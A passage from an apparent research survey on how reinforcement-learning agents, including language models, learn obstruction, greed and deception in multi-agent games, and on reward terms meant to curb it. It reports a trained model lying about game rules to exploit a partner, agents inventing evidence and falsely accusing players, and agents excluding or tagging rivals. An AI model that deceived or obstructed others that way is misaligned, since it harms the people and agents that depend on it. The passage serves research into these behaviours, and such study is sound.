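where *tⁱ* is the average step at which agent *i* collects an apple, and *I* is 1 at any step when the agent is out of the game and 0 otherwise. Efficiency is the group's harvest per step. Equality is 1 if all agents collect the same amount, and falls to 1/12 if one of the twelve collects everything. Sustainability is low if the agents collect most of their apples early, as they must if they strip the map. Peace is the average number of agents in play, so if three of the twelve are out at any given time it is 9.

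For roughly the first 900 episodes, apples stayed plentiful. The agents got no benefit from the beam and soon learned not to use it. They also became better at finding apples, until they were picking them faster than the map could replace them. At its lowest, the harvest was less than half what they had collected when moving at random, and the map was bare about halfway through each episode. From around episode 1,500 the agents learned to tag each other, at first only when apples were very scarce and later when they were more plentiful. Peace fell steadily. Efficiency and sustainability rose, and eventually slightly exceeded their original levels, because several agents were always out of the game, which gave the apples time to regrow.

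This sequence is better evidence than a high rate of tagging at the end of training would be. The beam was always available, but the same agents stopped using it when it gained them nothing and started again once removing a rival benefited them. The sequence also shows that by getting better at their own work, agents can create the scarcity that makes obstruction worthwhile. A developer who tracked only the total harvest would have seen it rise just as the agents began tagging one another again.

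Later work with language models confirms that reward can be a poor measure of how agents behave. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) trained small models in a version of this game, using the team's total harvest as the reward. More of the apple patches survived, but the reward hardly changed.

### When removal protects the resource

A tagged agent loses 25 steps of harvesting and the tagger gains from its absence, so each act of tagging meets the definition of obstruction. The overall effect of frequent tagging is less clear. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the tagging beam, the agents they trained often exhausted the apples before the episode ended. Some agents may therefore have lost out each time they were tagged but still gained overall from being in a group where tagging was common.

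Perolat and colleagues studied this with a Schelling diagram, which plots the average return from each of two policies against the number of players who choose one of them. Late in training, an agent that tagged earned more than one that didn't, however many others tagged, so every agent had a reason to tag. Yet the group collected the most when seven players were peaceful, meaning that they didn't tag. When more than five players were peaceful, switching another tagger to peaceful play raised the remaining taggers' returns and lowered those of the other peaceful players. The peaceful players therefore benefited from having some taggers around, probably because fewer players were competing for the apples. Tagging could still harm the group, which did worse when everyone tagged than with a mixture of taggers and peaceful players.

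Removal can also work as a punishment. *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes earlier experiments in which some agents were also made averse to earning less than others. These agents policed the rest, which was enough to teach restraint in this game. On a shared machine, an agent that stops a colleague's runaway job might be protecting everyone's access. An observer who saw only the stop command couldn't tell whether the agent was doing this or removing a competitor, but could learn more by checking whether it also stopped harmless jobs.

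### Territories and walls

Since all twelve agents could tag, some of the shooting may have been self-defence. In one experiment, Perolat and colleagues ruled this out by giving the beam to only one of the twelve. That agent learned to keep the others out of one area. It moved around less of the map than they did, collected more apples, and kept its own area well stocked, while the other eleven mostly stripped the rest. Once it had an area to itself, it benefited from leaving some apples unpicked because it could collect them later. This experiment is the clearest case of learned obstruction in either study, because the agents it shot could not shoot back.

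Perolat and colleagues then gave every agent the beam again and varied the map. One map had walls that divided the apples into regions with a single entrance each, another had extra entrances, and a third had no inner walls. Inequality was greater where an agent could guard a region by guarding one entrance. The first agent to learn how to keep others out of a region took most of the apples for a long time. Its lead eventually faded if the regions were equally productive, but lasted on a fourth map where one region grew apples faster than the others. On the maps with extra entrances or no inner walls, learning first gave no such advantage.

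Part of the obstruction therefore depended on the floor plan, which a designer can alter without changing the reward. In a shared computer system, the nearest equivalent to a single entrance is perhaps a lock or an administrator's permission that one agent can hold while the others wait. Nobody has shown that language agents would learn to guard locks or permissions the way these agents guarded a doorway, but the experiment gives a reason to let locks expire.

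### What later runs confirmed

*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the collapse of the harvest in a rebuilt version of the apple game, by then known as Commons Harvest, using a newer training algorithm and three maps. Agents with individual rewards ended with returns of 67 to 71, while agents that each received the group's total reward reached 338 to 420. On the open map, agents with individual rewards left an average of about one apple, compared with about 24 under the shared reward.

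The later recovery through tagging is less secure. In the runs by Guo and colleagues, agents with individual rewards stayed at the low level even on the map where each room had one entrance to defend. Wu (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, trained ten independent deep Q-networks, the same kind of learner that Perolat and colleagues used. Their average return peaked near 67 early in training and then fell to about 50, while sustainability dropped from about 480 to 260, with no later recovery. (Returns more than doubled when Wu added a reward for good reputation.)

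These runs don't refute the earlier result, because the games differ in ways that could matter. In both newer versions an agent sees only five squares in each direction, whereas in the 2017 version it saw 20 squares ahead and 10 to each side. An agent that can't see a rival coming will find it harder to learn to keep that rival out. The main training curves of Guo and colleagues also come from agents that share a single network, which makes it harder for one of them to become an owner and the others outsiders. Still, a developer shouldn't count on selfish agents to preserve a shared resource by fighting over it, because sometimes they use it up.

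Guo and colleagues also state the conditions for a dilemma among many players. Each player must get a higher reward when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, and higher than it would get by cooperating while the others defect. Defectors must also do better than cooperators when few others cooperate (fear) or when many do (greed). They found fear on all three Harvest maps. An agent did better by cooperating if everyone else did, but on the open map a single defector could spoil the others' returns by taking the last apple in a patch, after which nothing grew there again. On the map with two closed rooms, this took more than one defector, since a defector that had emptied one room still had to find the way into the other. Dividing a resource can therefore limit the damage from one careless agent, although walls also make it easier for an agent to shut others out.

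### A beam that the designers supplied

The agents of 2017 could remove a rival by tagging it, which was one of their eight actions. Training began with actions chosen at random, so before an agent had learned anything it fired about once every eight steps, or about 125 times in a 1,000-step episode. Some shots would hit by luck, and the apples that followed would reinforce them. A coding agent that could gain by stopping a colleague's job has to put together the right command, perhaps after finding the process and getting permission to end it. The games are therefore weak evidence that agents will discover obstruction through training when it isn't one of the actions they are given, though a language model may already have learned such commands from its training data.

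Agents that can attack each other don't always learn to do so. In two variants of the combat game in *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment*, agents learned not to attack opponents who were in range. In another variant, where they had no clear incentive to compete, they didn't seek each other out but attacked almost every time they met. This last result is hard to explain by scarcity, and it shows that agents can learn harmful habits even when the reward gives them no obvious reason to.

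An agent can also become aggressive because of the agents it trains with. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test games, includes an agent that was never rewarded for attacking but fights for territory after training alongside agents that were. In Gathering, where two agents learned together, some of the tagging may likewise have been a response to being tagged.

We can also learn little from these experiments about whether the habit persists in new surroundings. To measure the payoffs when a cooperator meets a defector, Leibo and colleagues had to pair agents from different training runs, so the aggressive agents did meet unfamiliar rivals. But they reported what the agents earned, not how often they fired, and the game had the same apples and beam.

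The networks had two hidden layers of 32 units and started with no concept of a rival, a colleague or a fair share. They could not have learned obstruction from human writing, which strengthens the case that reward alone can produce it. But the same lack of prior knowledge weakens any prediction about language models, which start with a lot of knowledge about both sharing and fighting.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) suggests how that knowledge might matter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote programs to play Gathering with ten agents, all running the same program, and revised them over three rounds. When the models saw only the average reward, they wrote elaborate combat routines that wasted actions. When they also saw figures for efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, they wrote programs that divided the map into territories and never fired. The instruction in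 both cases was to maximise reward per agent, and the harvests were nearly the same, at 4.58 and 4.59 apples per step for Gemini and 3.47 and 3.53 for Claude.

Because the agents were identical and the score was averaged across them, taking an apple from another agent gained nothing. The combat routines therefore probably came from what the models already assumed about such games, and a few extra numbers were enough to change the plan. The experiment didn't update any model's weights, so it can't show how reinforcement learning would have affected those assumptions.

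## Language models trained by reinforcement learning in mixed-motive games

Unlike the small networks that learned to shoot one another in a game about collecting apples, language models start with habits from human writing and from developers' fine-tuning before release, which often include a readiness to cooperate. Since 2025, several groups have trained language models further in games where the players' interests partly conflict. They mostly found greed, exploitation and deception, which are related to obstruction but distinct from it. Few of the games include an action that stops another player from acting.

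Piche and colleagues tested most directly whether cooperative habits survive when the reward counts only a player's own result.

### Three games and a rule for splitting

Each of Piche and colleagues' games has two players and lasts ten rounds. In the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, both players earn 3 in a round if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns 0. To keep the models from relying on descriptions of the game in their training data, the researchers left out its name and called the two moves A and B.

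In Split No-Comm, the players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls without talking. An item is worth 1 or 10 to a player, both players can see all the values, and at least one kind of item is worth more to one player than to the other. In Trust-and-Split, they divide ten coins. Each player privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players send one message each and then simultaneously propose how many coins to keep. Afterwards, both see the hands and proposals.

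The same rule settles both splitting games. If there are *q* items of a kind and the players ask for *p*ₐ and *p*ᵦ, player *a* receives

$$q_a=q\,\frac{p_a}{\max(q,\;p_a+p_b)}$$

so both get what they asked for if there is enough, and otherwise share the items in proportion to their requests.

Suppose Alice holds rock and Bob holds scissors. If Alice asks for 10 coins and Bob asks for none, Alice gets all 10 and scores 100. If Bob also asks for 10, the requests add up to 20 and each player gets 10 × 10/20 = 5 coins. Bob then scores 5 instead of 0, and Alice scores 50 instead of 100. Bob would do better to yield if he gave Alice's score a weight above 0.1. Each player holds the better hand about half the time, so two players who always yield to it average 50 points a round, compared with 27.5 for two who always ask for everything.

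Bob's request is exploitation rather than obstruction, because Alice can still ask for just as much in the next round. None of the three games lets a player lock the other out, so greedy play in them is at most indirect evidence about obstruction.

### Greed under individual reward

Piche and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, by letting each play against a copy of itself. They adapted GRPO to games with several rounds by grouping *K* games that started from the same random seed, and therefore had the same sequence of hands or item values. A player's **advantage** in round *t* of game *k* is its return from that round onwards, minus the average for the other games in the group:

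$$A_t^{(k)}=G_t^{(k)}-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{m\neq k}G_t^{(m)}$$

Training makes a move more likely if its advantage is positive. Each player's advantage depends only on its own score.

All the models ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, their payoffs started above the level for mutual defection and fell to it. In the splitting games, the Qwen models earned more than greedy play yields for a while and then fell back, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low payoffs and moved directly to greedy play. The Prisoner's Dilemma therefore provides the clearest evidence that training removed a cooperative habit, since Llama and Gemma cooperated little in the splitting games to begin with.

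In Split No-Comm, the prompt also encouraged greed by giving each model the goal of maximising its own total points. But the prompt stayed the same throughout training, so it can't by itself explain why the models changed.

In Trust-and-Split, the greedy models honestly told each other which hand they held, then asked for all ten coins. Lying would have gained them nothing, because the partner would have asked for ten coins whatever it heard.

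To see how much the results depended on the reward, Piche and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on the sum of both players' scores. The table gives average points per round in Trust-and-Split over eight training runs. It also covers training with Advantage Alignment, a method explained below.

| First player trained on | Second player trained on | First player's points | Second player's points |
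|---|---|---|---|
| Own score | Own score | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed score | Summed score | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed score | Own score | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own score | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed score | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The first two rows use the same model, game and learning algorithm, so the difference between them comes from the change in reward. In the third row, the greedy agent earns only 0.7 points more than a cooperator earns with another cooperator, but its partner loses 32.4 points.

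The cooperators averaged 17.5 against a greedy partner, even less than the split rule alone would predict. An agent that yields with the worse hand and asks for everything with the better one should average 25, so the cooperators must often have asked for fewer than ten coins even when they held the better hand. Training on the summed score had taught them to trust their partners, all of whom had been trustworthy during training.

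### Misstating the rules to a fixed partner

In another experiment, Piche and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on its own score in Trust-and-Split against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model whose weights they kept frozen. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to pull ahead, and the gap kept widening. It sometimes misstated the rules in its own favour. For example, when it held scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock, that it therefore valued the coins more, and that its partner should ask for fewer, and GPT-OSS-120B went along with this.

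The reward had no term for lying. But GPT-OSS-120B, unlike a greedy copy, changed its request in response to messages, so a false message could bring in coins. This deception goes further than greedy bidding because it works by leading the partner to a worse decision. The partner can still act, though, and GPT-OSS-120B could have ignored the claim in the next round.

Piche and colleagues saw the same pattern in a single run against GPT-5 nano, where exploitation began after about 150 steps. Both opponents were 2025 models run at low reasoning effort. In one exchange reproduced in the paper, GPT-OSS-120B reasoned about the arithmetic but not about whether its partner might be lying. More careful opponents might have made the tactic unprofitable, in which case training would not have reinforced it. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* also discusses *Opponent Shaping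 in LLM Agents* (2025), in which trained agents playing simpler repeated games steered opponents into outcomes the agents could exploit.

### Advantage Alignment

Summed reward produces agents that are easy to exploit, and individual reward produces agents that exploit. Piche and colleagues looked for a way to train agents that cooperate only with those who cooperate back. Earlier researchers had achieved this in small networks by calculating how an opponent would learn from each action, but the cost of that calculation grows with the square of the number of parameters. **Advantage Alignment** is a cheaper method, which changes the credit that player 1's move in round *t* receives to

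$$C_t^1=A_t^1+\beta\,\gamma\,A_t^2\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A_k^1$$

The first term, *A*ₜ¹, is player 1's own advantage, which is all that ordinary training uses. *A*ₜ² is the partner's advantage in the same round. The sum is of player 1's advantages in earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting most because γ is below 1. It is positive if player 1 has been doing well and negative if player 1 has been doing badly. β controls the strength of the added term, and when β is 0 the method reduces to ordinary training.

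The added term therefore weights the partner's result according to how player 1 has fared so far. The method assumes that the partner tends to choose moves that bring it higher returns. If player 1 is generous only after good rounds, the partner does better by treating it well.

When Bob yields the coins, Bob loses 5 points and Alice gains 50. In Trust-and-Split, Piche and colleagues divided points by 100 and set β to 2 and γ to 0.96. Ignoring later rounds, Bob's advantage is −0.05 and Alice's is +0.5, so ordinary training discourages yielding. If there was one earlier round and Bob's advantage in it was +0.5, the added term is 2 × 0.96 × 0.5 × (0.96 × 0.5), or about 0.46, and the total of +0.41 reinforces yielding. If Bob's earlier advantage was −0.5, the total is −0.51, which discourages yielding more strongly than ordinary training does.

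If Bob has been doing badly, a move that lowers Alice's advantage also earns positive credit, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. Training then reinforces the move partly because it harms Alice. That is one element of obstruction, although here the harm serves as retaliation, which Bob carries out just by asking for more coins.

Because of this feature, agents trained with too large a β learned to increase the added term by making their own advantages negative. Piche and colleagues therefore used the smallest β that reliably moved training away from greedy play.

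In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the resulting agents cooperated with each other and with unconditional cooperators. Against a constant defector, they lost the first round and then defected too. In Split No-Comm, they averaged 109.8 points with each other, about 86 per cent of the maximum, compared with 82.5 for two greedy players. Against a greedy player, they scored 82.0 to its 86.5, whereas an unconditional cooperator scored 68.3 to the greedy player's 141.7. However, they took advantage of an unconditional cooperator, scoring 134 points to its 102.7.

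Advantage Alignment agents also held up better than GPT-OSS-120B against a learning opponent. When Piche and colleagues froze one of these agents and trained a new model against it on individual reward, the new model learned to cooperate. Individual outcome reward can therefore lead to cooperation when the partner makes greed earn less reward than cooperation over a whole episode. Instructing an untrained model to play tit-for-tat, which means copying the partner's last move, worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but didn't produce robust cooperation in the splitting games.

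Piche and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time and ran each version three times. One part was a store of earlier copies of the agent, which served as opponents in about half the games. The table shows the average points the trained agents scored when they played each other.

| Version | Prisoner's Dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
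| Without earlier copies | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without the group average | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Without the added term (β = 0) | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

The added term was the only component that mattered in all three games. Without earlier copies to play against, agents in Split No-Comm went back to playing greedily. Without the group average, agents in Trust-and-Split barely improved on the untrained model, probably because the luck of the hands obscured the effect of their choices.

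The method is still unreliable. In each splitting game, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. In the failed runs, the probabilities the model used to generate text diverged from those the training software calculated, which led to bad updates and garbled language. When Piche and colleagues applied the Trust-and-Split settings unchanged to another model, Olmo3 7B, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text. They also did not test the method with more than two players, where an agent would need to work out whom to retaliate against.

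### A price war that training seldom tried

In the splitting games, a player punishes its partner by taking more for itself. A stricter test is whether an agent will harm another at a loss to itself, because it can then profit only through the effect on the other. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained small language models in a market where doing this would have been profitable.

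Two firms repeatedly set prices, and the cheaper one attracts more customers. Neither can gain by changing its price alone at the competitive price, but their joint profit is greatest at the higher monopoly price. Tran and Yu programmed a rival that undercut the monopoly price by 10 to 25 per cent about half the time. The rival stopped undercutting for ten periods only if the trained model responded with a price war, defined as a price at least 0.1 below both the competitive price and the rival's reduced price. A price war costs the model money at first and hurts the rival. It is profitable only because the rival then stops undercutting, so it passes both comparisons for obstruction, although the rival started the conflict.

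Responding to a rival's price cut with a price war early in an episode would have earned about one competitive period's profit more than matching the cut. But in nine GRPO runs with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, the models learned to match the cut and never learned to start the war. Each run gave about 40,000 answers to a cheating rival and tried the war in only 5 to 23 of them, or at most about once in 1,700. By comparison, the untrained agents in Gathering fired their beam about once every eight steps.

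The model's pretraining seems to explain much of this. To match a cut, the model only has to copy the rival's last price from the prompt, but the prompt doesn't contain the price for a war. Tabular Q-learners, simple programs that keep a score for every possible price, discovered the war in 49 of 50 runs when they had thirty times as much experience as the language models, but in only one of 50 when they had the same amount.

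Tran and Yu then replaced one in ten of the model's responses to cheating with a price war, and trained the model as if it had chosen the price war itself. In all four runs, the model learned to respond with a price war, and did so in 30 to 58 per cent of its own responses. It didn't learn this when they forced the price wars but left them out of the training updates. The models mostly used price wars only in situations like those where they had been made to try them. In three of the four runs, copies of the model playing each other at a different price went back to matching price cuts.

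These results are evidence against assuming that agents will learn every profitable way to harm a rival during training. But the models had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and a model that reasons well about deterrence might try the war on purpose. Without further training, models of up to 32 billion parameters tried it in at most 1.5 per cent of answers. Several open-weight models that Tran and Yu only prompted wrote about price wars or retaliation but never retaliated. GPT-5.2, also without further training, did respond to price cuts by cutting its own prices.

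A related weakness of GRPO is that the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same reward. For the same reason, a penalty for harmful behaviour can affect learning only if it differs between attempts. If two attempts earn 3 and 1, for example, subtracting a penalty of 2 from both still leaves them 1 above and 1 below their average. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, trained two small models in the Prisoner's Dilemma, auctions, negotiation and poker, with penalties for being exploitable, for colluding and for imposing costs on outsiders. They report that calculating exploitability separately for each attempt solved the problem. But the training procedure they print calculates one penalty for all attempts against a given opponent, which would cancel, so it's hard to tell how much the penalties contributed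 to their results.

### Killings and false accusations

Some researchers have trained language models in games where harming others is part of a player's role. In Among Us, crewmates complete tasks while a hidden imposter tries to kill them. After someone reports a body, the players discuss it and vote on whom to eject. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gave the imposter an action for killing a crewmate in the same room. A crewmate earned extra reward when its message made the others more confident about who the imposter really was, and the imposter earned extra reward when its message made them less confident.

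Imposters learned to accuse other players and to imitate the way crewmates talked. The untrained model already did this to a lesser extent. Crewmates, whose reward depended on persuading others of the right answer, sometimes invented evidence for it. Over repeated rounds of training against each other, crewmates won between 51 and 56 per cent of games. These results show that reinforcement learning can strengthen deception in a language model. They don't show that outcome reward alone leads to sabotage, because the rules made killing the imposter's job and training directly rewarded it for misleading other players.

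Sarkar and colleagues got an unintended result that is closer to excluding a colleague. When they trained all the crewmates at once, the crewmates sometimes learned to stay silent and vote out whoever spoke. This strategy won nearly every game at first, because only the imposter talked. A new crewmate who tried to share information would presumably have been voted out too. The researchers prevented this by keeping one crewmate's policy fixed during training.

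Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, separated outcome reward from rewards for particular social skills. They first trained one player in each of six games, usually in varying roles, with a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 otherwise. The results were erratic. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 and ended near 0.38. In One Night Werewolf, a shorter version, it ended about where it started. A player can lose after a clever accusation or win after a foolish one, so the result is weak evidence of which messages helped.

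They then trained a model to play the Minion in One Night Werewolf, who knows the werewolf's identity and wants the group to vote for someone else. The model chose an innocent player as a target and earned reward when others voted for that player instead of the werewolf. The share of votes that hit the target rose by 28.7 per cent for a DeepSeek model and 11.8 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 2 to 6 per cent for three others. The models learned to exclude a player through false accusation, but the Minion has to harm a player to win, and the training rewarded that harm directly. Training on outcomes alone had given erratic results, which suggests that the direct reward made the difference, though fixing the role may also have helped.

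In Avalon, the evil team can still win after losing the main game if its Assassin correctly identifies a hidden good player called Merlin. Zhang and colleagues trained a model only as the Assassin, and the win-or-lose reward alone was enough for it to improve steadily. The model also spoke less, often just agreeing with the others until the final choice. Outcome reward can therefore teach a model to target a particular opponent when the result depends mostly on one decision. The link between act and outcome might be just as direct on a shared server, where stopping one process may decide whether a task succeeds.

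Zhang and colleagues warn that rewarding task completion could encourage an agent to dominate a discussion or conceal uncertainty. They didn't test this in a shared task. Their experiments support the narrower claim that models can learn to influence others when rewarded for it.

### An unused zap in Cleanup

The game Cleanup includes a harmful action, but its players needn't be enemies. Seven agents share an orchard and a river, and apples grow only while the river is clean enough. Cleaning earns nothing directly, so agents rewarded for their own apples would have an incentive to leave it to others. Mao and Perrault avoided this conflict by rewarding every agent with the team's total harvest.

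An untrained 4-billion-parameter Qwen model could choose from nine basic actions, including zapping other players, but it never zapped anyone in 5,250 decisions. It fired the cleaning beam almost 96 per cent of the time, often facing the wrong way. Training with these basic actions raised that share to 98.4 per cent, and the team still collected no apples. Every attempt scored zero, so training had no better attempts to reinforce. The model's peaceful behaviour is weak evidence of restraint, because the model hardly ever tried anything but cleaning.

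Mao and Perrault then had the models choose from a menu of larger actions, such as eating a particular apple or cleaning a particular patch of dirt, and trained a separate set of weights for each agent. The same Qwen model went from zero to an average of about 93 apples per episode. In the run they examined closely, three agents learned to eat apples, while three learned to clean and ate none. The example menu in their paper does not include the zap action.

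Shared reward led to something like free-riding in Overcooked, a cooking game. In a kitchen where either of two cooks could make soup alone, one did nearly all the work and the other chose to wait 72 per cent of the time. Both knew how to make soup, since each delivered it when placed in the kitchen alone. In another kitchen, where neither could finish a soup without the other, they learned to pass ingredients across the counter.

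None of these studies trains a language model on its own success in a shared task where it has no assigned enemies and can easily disable a co-worker. Cleanup could provide that test if it were changed to reward each agent only for the apples it collects and to let agents zap each other.

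## Adding the effect on others to the reward

Piche and colleagues found that language models trained on their own scores became greedy, while those trained on the summed score let greedy partners take most of the points. Researchers have also tried letting agents give one another reward, and penalising inequality between agents, particular acts, and actions that reduce what others can do. Any of these can stop an agent from blocking a colleague if it outweighs the gain from blocking, which was 0.15 in the shared build server example.

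### Envy and guilt

Economists explain some generosity, and some spite, by supposing that people dislike unequal results whether they are behind or ahead. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, built this **inequity aversion** into the reward of learning agents. With *N* agents, agent *i* learns from

$$u_i=r_i-\frac{a}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_j-r_i,0)-\frac{b}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_i-r_j,0)$$

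where *r* is what each agent earned in the game, *a* is the strength of envy and *b* the strength of guilt. Agents earn rewards at different moments, so the researchers compared running totals in which older rewards faded, and let every agent see everyone's total.

With only two agents, the formula gives the other agent's reward a weight that changes sign depending on who is ahead. Relative to the agent's own reward, that weight is *b*/(1 − *b*) when the agent is ahead and −*a*/(1 + *a*) when it is behind. Hughes and colleagues got their best results with *a* = 5 and *b* = 0.05, which makes the weight about +0.05 when ahead and −0.83 when behind. An envious agent that has fallen behind therefore has something close to a relative reward, the kind that made blocking most profitable on the build server. Preventing blocking there took a weight of 0.375, so the guilt is also far too weak to prevent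 it.

Groups of five agents played Harvest, where overpicked apples stop growing back, and Cleanup, where apples grow only if someone cleans the river. In these versions, the beam fined its target instead of removing it. Each hit reduced the reward of the agent that fired by 1 and the reward of the agent it hit by 50. In Harvest, guilt helped a little and envy helped much more. One envious agent among five was enough, because it fined the agents that were taking too many apples. But the fines cancelled out much of the group's gain from having more apples. In Cleanup, envy didn't help, since fining an agent for eating apples doesn't teach it to clean. Guilt did help, and two of the five agents did most of the cleaning.

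When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt or envy signal, its benefit disappeared. So these terms help partly because they give an agent an early signal of damage that would otherwise reduce its own harvest only much later.

Envy can also make agents obstruct others when they otherwise wouldn't. In another experiment, two agents sat in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer agent could press a button that removed all the apples its neighbour hadn't yet collected, but got nothing for doing so. Agents that learned only from their own apples didn't press the button, but envious agents did. Suppose the rooms hold 10 and 20 apples, and *a* = 5. The poorer agent's reward is 10 − 5 × 10 = −40 if it doesn't press the button, and 10 if it presses it before its neighbour collects any apples. A developer who adds envy so that agents will police a shared resource also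 rewards them for harming whoever is doing best.

### Paying other agents

An agent with no regard for its colleagues might still leave them alone if they paid it to. On the build server, blocking gains the blocker 0.15 and costs its colleague 0.4, so both would prefer a payment of, say, 0.25 to a block. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, built agents that learn what to pay. Agent *j* trains on

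$$r^j=r^{j,\text{env}}+\sum_{i\neq j}p^{i\to j}$$

where the first term is its reward from the game and *p* is what agent *i* pays it for the actions that *i* observes. A separate network in each agent sets the payments. The other agents first update their policies using the payments they received, and everyone then plays a new episode. The payment network changes so as to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\hat r_t^{\,i,\text{env}}\right]-\kappa\sum_t\gamma^t\sum_{j\neq i}p_t^{i\to j}$$

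The first sum is the payer's own game reward in the new episode. The second, weighted by κ, is what it paid out in the old one. Only the payment network is trained to reduce the second sum, so the payer's policy doesn't learn to avoid situations in which it has to pay.

The benefit is clear in a game called Escape Room, where a door opens only if another agent pulls a lever. Leaving through the door earns 10 points and each change of position subtracts 1, so two agents can earn at most 9 between them. Agents trained on their own reward either stayed where they were or went to the door and found it shut. Yang and colleagues' agents, which learned to reward each other, came close to 9. The researchers also gave ordinary agents an extra action that sent a reward to the other agent, but this worked only in some runs. Such a reward changes the recipient's behaviour in later episodes, and ordinary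 training counts only what happens in the current one.

In a two-agent version of Cleanup, one agent learned to clean while the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded it for cleaning. Together they collected more than inequity-averse agents, which ended up competing for apples. Late in training, however, the collecting agent also rewarded cleaning shots that missed the waste.

The paying agent still gives no weight to other agents' rewards. When Yang and colleagues paired a paying agent with an ordinary learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the paying agent paid its partner to cooperate and then defected. Their joint reward from the game was near −3, compared with −2 for two cooperators. The researchers leave open how to stop an agent from using payments to exploit others. Payments could also encourage threats, because an agent that can be paid not to block its colleagues has a reason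 to appear willing to block them. The payments in these experiments could not be negative, so other agents could not fine it for making threats.

### Valuing what others can still do

In *Be Considerate*, the reward depends on the state in which an agent leaves the world. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, give the agent its normal reward until the episode ends, and then add a term for whoever comes next:

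$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\alpha\sum_{V}P(V)\,V(s')\qquad\text{if }s'\text{ ends the episode}$$

Each *V* is a value function, which gives the return that somebody else can expect when starting from state *s′*. *P* is the designer's estimate of how likely each one is to apply. The weight α, which they call a caring coefficient, is the weight on others. (In their version the agent's own reward has an adjustable weight too, here set to 1.)

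Suppose a robot has to deliver a trolley and gets a reward of −1 for each step. The short route takes 6 steps and leaves the trolley in a doorway, while the long route takes 10 and leaves the doorway clear. A colleague then needs 5 steps to go through the doorway, or 17 to go round if it is blocked. Without discounting, the rewards are as follows.

| Route | Robot's own reward | Colleague's return | Robot's reward with the added term |
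|---|---|---|---|
| Short, door blocked | −6 | −17 | −6 − 17α |
| Long, door clear | −10 | −5 | −10 − 5α |

The long route is better when 12α is more than 4, so the robot keeps the door clear if α is above 1/3. With outcome reward alone, it would block the door. This interference would be collateral, because the robot gains nothing from the colleague's detour, but the added term penalizes harm to the colleague whether or not the robot gains from it.

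If the colleague has a one in four chance of needing the door, the expected loss falls from 12 to 3, and α has to exceed 4/3 for the robot to leave the door clear. A robot that weights its colleague equally with itself would block the door, which saves steps on average. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also describe a cautious version that considers only the worst case with any chance of happening, which brings the threshold back to 1/3 however unlikely the colleague is to come.

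An experiment tested the idea in a grid world where two agents need the same key to enter a factory. In this experiment, both agents acted at the same time, and the learning agent received a share of the other agent's reward throughout.

| Weight on the colleague | Learning agent | Colleague | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

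With almost no weight on its colleague, the agent left with the key. Returning it meant a loss of 1 for the agent but spared the colleague a loss of 90, so a weight just over 1/90 was enough to change the agent's behaviour. With a weight above 1, the agent let its colleague use the key first and lost as much as the colleague gained. A very small weight on others therefore captured the whole benefit, but only because the harm was large and the agent could avoid it while losing little.

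Putting too much weight on one colleague can harm another. In a second grid world, an agent could reach the exit by crossing somebody's garden, which lowered the owner's reward by 20. With a weight of 1 on the owner, the agent walked around the garden. With a weight of 10, it gave up 50 of its own reward to build a fence that kept a third agent out of the garden, so the third agent had to take a longer route. The fence is obstruction in the strict sense, since it's worth building only because it stops someone.

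The agent also receives the added term only when the episode ends, so an agent that has already done damage may get more reward by never finishing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen if every step is penalized and rewards aren't discounted, as in the door example. Their proof doesn't cover a coding agent that isn't penalized for taking longer.

### Fines for harmful acts

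A developer can also penalise specific acts instead of valuing other people's prospects. The MACHIAVELLI benchmark (Pan and colleagues, 2023) made this possible for text games. It contains 134 games in which the player repeatedly chooses from a list of actions, with labels marking the choices that harm other characters, deceive them or gain power. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the main comparison on ten of the games, training a separate small network on each game's points.

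To reduce harm, Pan and colleagues had added a text classifier, or "artificial conscience", which scores how harmful an action looks. During training it lowers the agent's estimate of the action's value:

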